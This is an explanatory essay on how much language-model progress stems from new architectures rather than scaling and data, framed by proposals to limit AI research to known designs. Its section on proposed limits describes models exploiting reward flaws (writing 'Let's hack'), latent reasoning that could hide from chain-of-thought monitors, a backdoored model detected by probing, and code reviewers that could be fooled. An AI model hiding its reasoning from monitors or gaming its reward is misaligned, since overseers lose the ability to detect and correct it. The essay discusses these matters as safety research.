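# How much AI progress comes from new architectures, and what a limit to known designs would cost

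## What architectures and scaling are, and why the split matters

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Its architecture is the structure of that function, meaning which operations it performs, in what order, and how its parts connect. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved greatly since the early 2010s. Over the same period, developers used more computing power for training, collected better data, found better training methods, and replaced or modified the architecture.

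How much of the improvement came from the architecture is a practical question as well as a historical one. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, and one idea for keeping that research safe is to confine it to architectures already in use. How much progress this rule would sacrifice depends on how much new architectures contribute.

### Parameters, data and training compute

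Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions or more. Training sets the parameters' values. The network receives a passage of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the text. A procedure called the optimizer then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

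Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This applies to networks that use every parameter for every token; some recent designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 25,000 times as much.

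Learning to predict text is the first phase of training, which developers call pretraining. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

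### How an LSTM and a transformer process a sentence

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing," a model has to use the subject, "keys", to predict "are" rather than "is", even though "cabinet" is nearer to the verb.

In 2012, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, recalls, the best language models were recurrent networks that struggled to form coherent sentences. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the recurrent design that led the field before 2017. It takes the sentence one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. At step t the update is

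c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

Here c is the memory and g is the new material computed from the current token. The factors f and i are "gates", learned functions with values between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new material to write. (A third gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network can use.) In the example, c has to retain the fact that "keys" is plural through "to", "the" and "cabinet". It usually can over four words, but over four hundred, later material tends to overwrite that fact. The steps also can't run at the same time, because step 5 needs the result of step 4. This is a problem on modern AI chips, which are fast because they do many operations at once.

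The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, has no running memory of this kind. It uses a calculation called attention. For each position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at all earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. At the position of "cabinet", the network can put most of the weight on the word "keys" and draw on it directly, even if the two words are a page apart. During training, the network can process all positions in a text at once. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A transformer repeats attention, followed by a small ordinary network at each position, through dozens of layers.

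Both designs do the same job and train on the same text with the same kind of loss. They differ in how much loss they end up with for a given amount of compute, and all the estimates are attempts to measure that difference.

### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as networks and datasets grow. The usual formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 in their work on a model named Chinchilla, is

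L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training. E is the part that no amount of scaling removes, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would roughly halve A/N^α, since 10^0.3 is about 2.

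Architecture affects the constants in the formula and isn't a variable itself. If you train a family of LSTMs and a family of transformers at many sizes and fit the law to each, you will get different values of A, α and the other constants. Changing the optimizer or the data also changes the constants, which is a large part of why the effect of architecture is hard to isolate.

For questions about compute it helps to collapse the two penalties into one. Suppose a developer divides each compute budget C between parameters and data in the best possible way. With C = 6ND, both penalties then shrink at the same rate, and the law becomes

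L = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

If α and β are both 0.3, γ is 0.15. Because this exponent is small, a modest improvement in K has the same effect as a large increase in compute. If a new design lowers K by a tenth, the old design needs about twice the compute to catch up, because (1/0.9)^(1/0.15) is close to 2.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

That "twice the compute" is a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines it as the FLOP needed to reach some level of performance with the old algorithm, divided by the FLOP needed with the new one. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a CEG of 2.

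Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains accumulated so far. If an innovation halves the compute needed for a given capability, a developer who spends 10^24 FLOP using it has 2 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability. Many authors call this "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI, in an essay in its Gradient Updates newsletter, says the term is probably a bit of a misnomer, because better data also lowers the compute requirement and may account for most of the fall.

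Stating a gain requires a baseline, a measure of performance, and often an amount of compute. The measure is usually pretraining loss because it is easy to compare across models, even though users care about finished tasks. If a new design lowers K and leaves γ alone, its gain is the same at every scale, and on a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute the whole curve shifts sideways. If the design raises γ, the curve gets steeper and the gain grows with compute. Raising γ from 0.15 to 0.18, for example, makes the gain ten times larger with every 100,000-fold increase in compute. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm worth 2x at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000x at 10^25. A single number for such a gain omits how it changes with compute, which is the most important thing about it.

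### Why shares use logarithms

Suppose that over some period a new architecture brought a twofold gain and better data an eightfold gain. The gains multiply, so together they make a sixteenfold gain. How much of that gain is due to the architecture?

Counting in plain multiples gives no stable answer. Put the architecture first: it takes effective compute from 1 to 2, a rise of 1 out of a total rise of 15, or 7%. Put it second, and it takes effective compute from 8 to 16, a rise of 8 out of 15, or 53%. Same innovation, same gain. Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. In base 2 the gains are 1 and 3 and the total is 4, so the architecture's log share is 25% and the data's is 75%, whichever came first. In general

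log share = log(gain of the innovation) / log(total gain)

and the base of the logarithm makes no difference.

The architecture's share depends on which total is the denominator. If training compute also rose 16-fold over the period, effective compute rose 256-fold, or 8 doublings. The architecture then accounts for 25% of software progress but 12.5% of total progress. Both figures are correct, but two people who quote them without saying which total they mean will appear to disagree by a factor of two. The method also assumes that the gains multiply. Where two innovations fix the same weakness, the second adds less than it would alone, so shares computed from separate measurements won't add up to 100%.

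### Who has proposed a limit

The main reason to confine research to known designs is that safety researchers build and test their tools on existing models, and some of those tools depend on how the models work inside.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest case. A second automated system reads the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes and flags signs of intended misbehaviour. It has caught models exploiting flaws in their reward, and these models often wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the architecture makes this monitoring possible. Inside a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To return a result from the top layers to the bottom ones for further work, the model has to write a token and read it back in.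 A long enough chain of serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text. People can understand that text by default, but this is a tendency from pretraining that the architecture doesn't guarantee.

Latent-reasoning designs keep intermediate steps as lists of numbers inside the network instead of writing them out as text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes this as a trade for efficiency. Such a model might never need to put its reasoning into words, in which case people could no longer monitor that reasoning just by reading it. Probing could still reveal some of it. In a 2026 experiment that the paper cites, Ramjee probed the internal states of a latent-reasoning model with a planted backdoor and could detect misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine.

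Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say only that developers "might consider whether to proceed with a novel model architecture" if nobody can monitor its reasoning, and should document the decision if they deploy the model. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) goes further. It says that if a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) is to rely on monitoring, the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs [large language models] with monitorable chains-of-thought", though it accepts a second model that translates the reasoning into text as a substitute.

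*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The treaty's "AI Technique Whitelist" is the closest thing to a binding list of known designs. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100-class chips, "may only use techniques on this list", and inspectors would check the training code before the run begins. The techniques covered include architectures, optimizers, data curation, data generation and training algorithms, including those for post-training. Prompting is exempt because it doesn't change the model's parameters. A separate article restricts the research itself, including "improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would significantly raise capabilities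 or dramatically cut the compute needed.

Scher and colleagues want to stop capabilities from advancing, which is not the purpose of the monitoring papers. They treat a novel method in someone's code as evidence of forbidden research. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors must watch also shrinks threefold each year, until ordinary computers become a concern. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress, and point out that a similar jump could come with little warning.

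Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, discusses how to enforce restrictions without settling which research to ban. He expects that by the time any agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, "perhaps all of it". Close surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people, but software is easy to copy and hard to find. One of his 28 candidate mechanisms is an AI reviewer that screens a company's code and reports only that it contains, say, a novel training algorithm. A limit on automated researchers inside a company could work in much the same way, but it would also require somebody to make sure that the reviewer sees all the code and can't be fooled.

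Other proposals are less directly related to the idea. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a plan in July 2026 that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Forethought says that under the plan, *AI 2040*, the largest training runs keep growing, from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, while algorithmic progress slows down. According to Hardin (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a coalition of faith groups, labour unions and others issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on March 4, 2026. Its clause headed "No Reckless Architectures" says AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate, autonomously self-improve" or resist shutdown. Despite its heading, the clause restricts what a system can do, so a plain transformer could violate it and an entirely new network structure could comply.

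### What the split decides

These proposals differ in whether a developer could make up for a forbidden architecture by using more compute. Under the treaty draft it mostly could not, because training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal whatever the method. Under a plan like *AI 2040* it could, so the effect of a limit can be measured by how much extra compute the developer would need.

In the invented example, the architecture gain is 2 and the data gain is 8. A developer limited to known architectures would keep the data gain but lose the architecture gain, so it would need twice the training compute to get the same result. If the two gains were swapped, it would need eight times the compute. The more progress depends on new architectures, the more extra compute the limit would require. The scope of the list matters just as much. A whitelist modeled on the treaty would also cover data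 methods, so developers could lose both gains. A list of architectures alone would sacrifice less progress but also protect less, since Korbak and colleagues expect that heavier reinforcement learning could make an ordinary transformer's reasoning drift away from readable English without any change in architecture.

Some designs gain a larger advantage as compute grows. A developer limited to listed designs keeps that advantage for those designs and forgoes only the gains from unlisted ones. But Forethought argues that more compute also makes undiscovered designs easier to notice. If nobody had found the transformer until 2026, it says, even an awful implementation would have beaten the LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold. This argument concerns attempts to prevent such designs from being discovered. A rule against using them could still hold after they were discovered, but developers who obeyed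 it would then know what they were giving up.

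## Deciding what counts as a new architecture

Two people who agree on every measured gain can still attribute different shares of progress to architecture, because they classify the same change differently. DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight Chinese model from 2026, differs from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 in nearly every component, but its developers write that they kept the transformer. Epoch AI similarly writes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, "don't look that different" as algorithms. Another reader could compare the same components and count seven changes of architecture.

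### Three places to draw the line

A model's architecture consists of its operations, their order and the connections between them. This is what you need to know, besides the trained parameters, to compute the model's output. You don't need to know which optimizer the developer used, how the learning rate (the size of each parameter shift) changed during training, how the developer balanced parameters against data, what the data was, or what happened in post-training. These have already had their effect on the parameters' values, so none of the three lines below includes them. Making the same network bigger counts as scaling.

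The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is hard to classify. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its weights, its tokenizer, a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it. It seems sensible to follow that definition in treating the tokenizer as separate from the architecture, since the tokenizer runs before the network does.

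Under a narrow definition, a change counts as a new architecture only if it replaces the core mechanism by which one part of a text influences another. The move from the LSTM to the transformer qualifies.

The middle line adds two kinds of change, the first of which is mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same small network after each attention step. A mixture of experts has many such networks side by side, and a router sends each token through a few of them. The second kind of change is any layer that replaces full attention in part of the model. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) traces these hybrids to H3, a 2023 design that stacked attention with state-space layers, which carry a fixed-size memory along the text, much as an LSTM does. The two kinds of change are independent, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language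 Models* (2026) points out that Jamba has both.

The wide definition counts any change to the computation as a new architecture. This includes changes to normalization (rescaling the numbers between steps to keep them in a workable range), the activation function (the simple non-linear function inside each layer) and the position encoding (which gives the network each token's position in the text).

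An invented example shows how much the choice of line matters. Suppose software progress since GPT-2 totals 1,000x, with mixture of experts and new attention layers together contributing 4x and the smaller changes contributing 2x. Architecture's share of the progress, measured in logs, is then 0% on the narrow line, 20% on the middle line and 30% on the wide one. The starting date also matters. If the period begins before the transformer, and the transformer contributed another 10x, the three shares become 25%, 40% and 48%. Estimates of the share can't be compared unless they state both the line and the starting date.

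### GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4, part by part

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the newer model in enough detail to classify each difference. The table uses the larger version, V4-Pro.

| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Lines that count the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Each position draws on every earlier one | Two alternating kinds of attention over compressed text, plus a window of recent tokens | Middle, wide |
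| Network after each attention step | One network for all tokens | Mixture of experts | Middle, wide |
| Connections between layers | One running sum | Several parallel streams with learned mixing | Wide |
| Activation function | GELU | SwiGLU | Wide |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm, with an extra step inside attention | Wide |
| Position encoding | A learned vector for each position | Rotary encoding on part of each vector | Wide |
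| Attention weights | Always add up to 1 | Can add up to less than 1 | Wide |
| Training target | The next token | Several coming tokens, through extra modules | Modules: wide. Target: none |
| Size | 1.5 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens of context | 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active per token), 1 million tokens of context | None |
| Optimizer | Adam type | Muon for most parameters, AdamW for the rest | None |
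| Pretraining data | About 40 GB of web pages linked from Reddit | 33 trillion tokens | None |
| Post-training | None | Separate specialist models, trained partly by reinforcement learning, then merged into one | None |

On the narrow line, then, seven years of work produced no new architecture at all.

Most of the rows are easy to place. The connections between layers are a good example of a change that only the wide line counts. In GPT-2 each layer adds its output F to a running vector x:

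x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

DeepSeek-V4 widens x into several parallel copies, X, and learns how to mix them:

X_(l+1) = B·X_l + C·F(A·X_l)

A selects what the layer reads, C determines where its output goes, and B mixes the copies with one another. In an earlier version of this scheme, B was unconstrained, and DeepSeek found that training often became numerically unstable in networks with many layers. DeepSeek therefore requires the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1, which stops the mixing step from amplifying the signal. The scheme is a real change to the computation, but the rest of the network could stay as it was.

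The attention row is harder to place. In half of the scheme, the network merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens (four at a time, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explainer), scores the merged entries with little compute and attends only to the highest-scoring ones. In the other half, it merges far larger groups and attends to all the merged entries. The row seems to fit best on the middle line, because distant tokens no longer have their own entries for later positions to use. Somebody could reasonably move it to the wide line, though, since the scheme is still attention, with queries and keys.

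Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is harder to classify under these definitions. Its model card lists 93 layers, of which 24 use a form of attention over the full text and 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Despite its name, KDA is a recurrent layer with a fixed-size memory. According to SGLang, which makes software for running models, this mix needs 27 KB per token to store earlier text, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers used attention. The model has no position encoding because the recurrent layers already carry information about word order.

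Moonshot has replaced the core mechanism in three-quarters of K3's layers with a descendant of the family that the transformer displaced. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, still calls the model a "mixture-of-experts transformer". That label is defensible as long as the remaining 24 layers supply the direct lookup across the whole text, and K3 belongs on the middle line for the same reason. But there is no obvious number of attention layers below which the core mechanism counts as replaced, so anyone who uses the narrow line should say how they treat hybrids.

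The choice of line also affects older comparisons. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that Alibaba's Qwen3 model family has an architecture and training setup "practically identical" to Llama 2's, which Meta released in 2023. That is fair for the Qwen3 models that use all their parameters for every token. But the family also includes mixture-of-experts models, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* groups with DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Under the middle line, these models have a different architecture from Llama 2.

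A line that works for measurement may work poorly for a rule. A ban on everything beyond the wide line would forbid a new activation function, which has no evident effect on whether people can read a model's reasoning. A ban at the narrow line would permit the switch from GPT-2's attention to K3's recurrent layers, even though some tools for inspecting attention might not work on them. *Not All Attention Is Equal* leaves that question open even for a milder change, the compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model. The paper gives that design no score until somebody assesses whether the interpretability tools for standard attention work on it.

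### What outsiders know about closed models

The table exists only because DeepSeek published its design. Outsiders have very little information with which to classify the leading American models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes a closed model as a "hidden procedure" that takes in text and returns text, and may contain several language models along with other components. A user can't tell from the answers whether the network is a mixture of experts, or how many of its layers use attention.

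Developers do sometimes hint at the architecture of their models. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, referred to "the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use" (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). If Amodei was right about his competitors, his remark answers the question for the narrow line as of that date, but not for the other two.

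This gap affects the most important models. DeepSeek estimates that V4 is roughly three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, and Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference might come from compute, data, post-training or an unpublished architecture. People who estimate architecture's share of progress at the frontier assume that unpublished architectures explain little of the difference, which nobody outside the companies can check.

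### Why the transformer has lasted

Apart from recent hybrids such as K3, the leading language models have used attention in every layer since soon after 2017. One explanation is that researchers tried the alternatives and gained little from them. Any developer could have profited from a cheaper design, and in 2023 H3 provided a way to combine attention with recurrent layers. Yet Millidge says that from 2022 to 2024 developers enlarged their models and improved their data while core architectures stayed essentially the same, with bigger changes coming only from 2025 on.

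Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer itself and the correct balance of parameters and data, add up to less than 10x. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers get close to maximum efficiency soon after they settle on what they are trying to do. He wrote the post quickly and says he has no experience of training language models. His view doesn't cover paradigm shifts, and a replacement for the transformer would probably be one. So even if he is right, his argument applies mostly to changes that fall between the narrow and the wide line.

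The other explanation is lock-in. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the standard processors of the time ran instructions one at a time and were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Deep networks took off only after researchers started using graphics chips, which had been developed for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

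Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages made for logical rules. Hooker thinks this helped keep rule-based AI popular.

Once an approach has won, the hardware follows it. A new generation of chips, by Hooker's figures, costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people go on using it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for models that already have customers. Hooker's example of a casualty is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its unusual operations ran terribly on chips built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to the transformer and suggests text diffusion as the possible loser. (Text diffusion models refine a whole passage over several rounds, where a transformer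 usually writes one token after another.)

The transformer was probably lucky in the hardware available, because its parallel training suits graphics chips far better than the LSTM's step-by-step reading. Years of work on software and settings have since widened its lead, and a new architecture starts without the benefit of that work.

One reply to Hooker, made in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), is that researchers can also steer hardware design, for example by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet. DeepSeek does something like this in its V4 report, where it asks chipmakers for a particular ratio of computing speed to bandwidth. But meeting that request would make the next chips better suited to DeepSeek's own kind of transformer, so this sort of influence can strengthen the lock-in as well as weaken it.

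### Evidence that would tell the two explanations apart

Researchers can test these explanations by comparing designs both at equal FLOP and in hours or dollars. If alternatives offer little gain, they should fail to beat the transformer even at equal FLOP and with equal tuning. If lock-in is the reason, some alternatives should win at equal FLOP but lose in hours or dollars, and that disadvantage should shrink as engineers write better software for them. Compute-equivalent gains are measured in FLOP, so they can include an advantage that nobody can use on today's chips.

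A similar test can show whether a new design lags because it has been tuned too little. Researchers can give both designs the same number of trial runs to find good settings, then double that number several times. If the new design keeps catching up, it had been undertuned. The trials should also cover a wide range of compute, because a design with a steeper scaling curve can look worthless in a small experiment.

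Recent hybrids cast doubt on the simple version of the first explanation, that nothing beats full attention, though they are only a partial test. In *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's team claims the first mix of recurrent and attention layers to outperform full attention "under fair comparisons". This is a developer's claim about its own design, but Moonshot then built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on it, which suggests confidence in the result. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 recurrent layers, and that GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, uses the same kind of layer.

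The same case shows how lock-in works. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes how Moonshot restricted how fast the layer's memory fades, so that the whole calculation could run as dense matrix multiplication in 16-bit numbers. Moonshot also had to write new software for reusing stored text, because the standard method didn't suit the recurrent layers. A determined company can evidently do this work, but the layer succeeded only after its designers had adapted its calculation to the kind of operations that transformers already use.

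Nothing comparable exists for designs that can't easily be treated this way. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have worked on different hardware, and that researchers have no cheap way to test one algorithm on many kinds of chip. AI companies' unpublished failures would also help, since a long list of well-tuned alternatives that performed worse at equal FLOP would favour the first explanation. For now, the historical record shows what new architectures contributed among designs that run well on matrix-multiplication chips. That may be the right quantity for forecasting the next few years, when the chips will be similar, but it's a weak guide to what a very different design could do on different hardware.

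### Common errors in counting

A frequent mistake is to compare a carefully tuned new architecture with an untuned baseline. Under the scaling law with an exponent γ of 0.15, a baseline whose reducible loss is 5% too high because of a poor learning rate needs about 1.4 times the compute to make up the difference (1.05^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.4). The new architecture then appears to provide a 1.4x gain that comes from the baseline's poor tuning.

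*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) contains a good example of a controlled comparison. It trains three versions of a hybrid model with 31.6 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The versions share the training recipe, the attention layers and the size of the recurrent memory, and differ only in the type of recurrent layer. Since the three types have slightly different numbers of parameters, the experimenters adjusted another part of the network to even out the totals. Even in a design like this, a shared recipe may suit one version better than the others. Tuning each version separately, with the same budget, would deal with that.

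Another mistake is to call the whole model recipe "architecture". Moonshot AI's model card for K3 lists a gain of about 2.5x over Kimi K2 in "overall scaling efficiency" under the heading "New Architecture" and mentions only structural changes. The company's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes the same gain to those changes "together with refined training and data recipes", and the abstract of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), agrees. None of the three sources gives a breakdown. If architecture accounted for half of the gain in logarithmic terms, its own gain would be 1.6x.

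Byrnes's "less than 10x" has a similar problem if someone reads it as a figure for architecture. His category includes optimizers and tokenizers, which fall outside all three lines. It excludes the attention variants that make long texts practical to process, which he puts in a separate category that he doesn't know how to quantify. His number could therefore be too high or too low for architecture alone.

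An estimate based on pretraining loss and training compute also captures little or none of the gain from changes that make a model more efficient to run. Raschka observes that most of the new components in K3 are of this kind. DeepSeek-V4's attention is another example, since at a million tokens of context V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed. An estimate can also overstate a gain unless it subtracts any added cost of training. K3's new connections between layers lower the loss slightly but, by Raschka's account, add about 4% to that cost.

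## Estimating the share from the record of past models

Since 2012, hundreds of papers have reported how large a language model was, how much text it trained on and how well it predicted a standard test text. Researchers can use this record to estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same result, and how much of that reduction came with the switch to the transformer.

The approach began with image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such estimates depend on the performance target. If the target is easy, extra compute soon lets early models reach it, and algorithms look unimportant. Early models might never reach a hard target at any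 affordable size, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. The choice of target alone can change estimates of the pace about tenfold. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one statistical model to many image classifiers. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, and credited algorithms with 25–70% of the improvement.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied that method to language. Most later discussions of the transformer's contribution start from its estimates.

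### Fitting a scaling law to old models

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers, all with results on at least one of three old test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank. The method needs each model's test loss, publication date, number of parameters N and number of training tokens D, which were available for about 231 of the models. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, to avoid counting near-identical variants as independent evidence.

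The starting point is the scaling law for loss, without the irreducible term E, which these data are too noisy to pin down. Ho and colleagues then let parameters and data become more effective each year:

L = A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are yearly growth rates. The effective number of parameters, N·e^(nt), is the number that a model from the reference date would have needed to do equally well, and D·e^(dt) is the effective amount of data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d when actual compute stays fixed, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2/(n + d) years.

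This formula represents algorithms only through the date. It has no variable for whether a model is an LSTM, which optimizer trained it or how clean its data was, so it attributes any improvement that N and D can't explain to the passage of time.

In such a formula, the exponents could differ between test texts, for example, or progress could affect only the data term. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications and compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to all the models except one, predicting that model's loss, and repeating this for every model. In the version they chose, A and B differ between test texts and everything else is shared. It explains about 91% of the variation in the losses left out of the fit. Some alternatives did almost as well, including versions in which the exponents change over time. So it is hard to tell from the record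 whether progress shifted the scaling curve sideways or made it steeper.

The fitted values imply that n is about –0.01 and d about 1.27. The measured progress therefore comes from tokens of training text, which became about 3.6 times as effective each year, while parameters became no more effective over the period. The values of n and d give a halving time of 0.69/1.26 years, or 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and got a median of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

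Ho and colleagues' headline estimate, which pools their different specifications, is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. The abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Halving every 8 months means the compute needed falls by nearly 3x a year, compared with 1.5x for 22 months and 64x for 2 months. The March 2024 preprint had reported a much narrower range of 5 to 14 months, which people still quote. Epoch AI adds that Parker Whitfill, an economist who has criticised the method, found a bug in the code, though fixing it changed the numbers little.

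A simpler check on the same record gives a slower pace. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the loss of two transformers, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and fitted a line to the compute those models used. The compute needed to match the loss halved every 11.7 months in one case and every 16.6 months in the other. Both lines are based on only a few models, but they don't depend on the formula.

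### Splitting the gain between scaling and algorithms

The nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain about 14.4 halvings at the pooled median of 7.5 months, which implies a gain of roughly 22,000x from better algorithms. Over the same years, the compute that developers used rose about a million-fold. Effective compute therefore grew about 22 billion-fold, and algorithms account for 42% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. Their data contain no gain of even 10,000x between two actual models.

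They also split the improvement with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among several contributors. The method adds the contributors one at a time, measures how much each one improves the result, and averages each one's improvement over all possible orders. In the earlier invented example, the architecture brought 7% of the gain when it came first and 53% when it came second, so its Shapley share is the average, 30%, compared with a log share of 25%.

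In the language study, the contributors are larger models, more data and the yearly gains in effectiveness, and the result they divide is the fall in predicted perplexity. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) Ho and colleagues compared pairs of well-known models:

| Models compared | Better use of data | Larger models | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 RNN and 2016 LSTM | 44% | 17% | 40% |
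| 2012 RNN and 2018 transformer | 32% | 48% | 21% |
| 2016 LSTM and 2018 transformer | 18% | 83% | 0% |
| 2018 transformer and 2021's GPT-3 | 7% | 63% | 30% |

(An RNN is a recurrent network. Rounding takes some rows slightly over 100%. Ho and colleagues leave out better use of parameters, because its share is almost always 0%.)

Across all such pairs, they attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. The share from algorithms is smaller in the later pairs. The estimated pace of algorithmic progress didn't fall after the transformer appeared, so one likely reason is that spending on compute rose sharply from around 2018.

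The 18% in the third row is the share assigned to the two years between the models, not to the transformer, even though architecture is the most obvious difference between them. The formula behind the table uses only the models' sizes and publication dates, so an LSTM of the same size and date as the transformer would have received the same share. The Shapley split therefore separates scaling from everything else and can't give a share for architecture.

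### The transformer's contribution

To estimate the effect of architecture, Ho and colleagues changed the formula so that the predicted loss of a transformer is multiplied by a constant s, between 0 and 1. They fitted this formula to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. They estimated that a transformer's loss is about 5.4% lower than that of a non-transformer with the same number of parameters, amount of data and date (90% interval 3.8–6.9%).

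The next step is to convert 5.4% into compute. Ho and colleagues calculated the loss that the formula predicts for a transformer of a given size, and then how much more compute a non-transformer would need to reach it. At 10^25 FLOP the answer is 9.6x, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. At 10^22 FLOP it is 8.4x. The log share is then

log 9.6 / log 22,000 ≈ 23%

of all algorithmic gains from 2014 to 2023, or nearly two years' worth of progress. As a share of the growth in effective compute, with the extra hardware included, it is a little under 10%.

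Many people know the preprint's figure, a gain of 7.2x with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which makes the share log 7.2/log 22,000, or about 20%. Scher and colleagues cite it in their draft treaty. It doesn't appear in the version published at NeurIPS, although the conclusion there still gives a range of "3x and 46x", apparently left over from the preprint. The revision makes little difference to the share, but the revised figure of 9.6x is the better one for estimating the loss from doing without the transformer.

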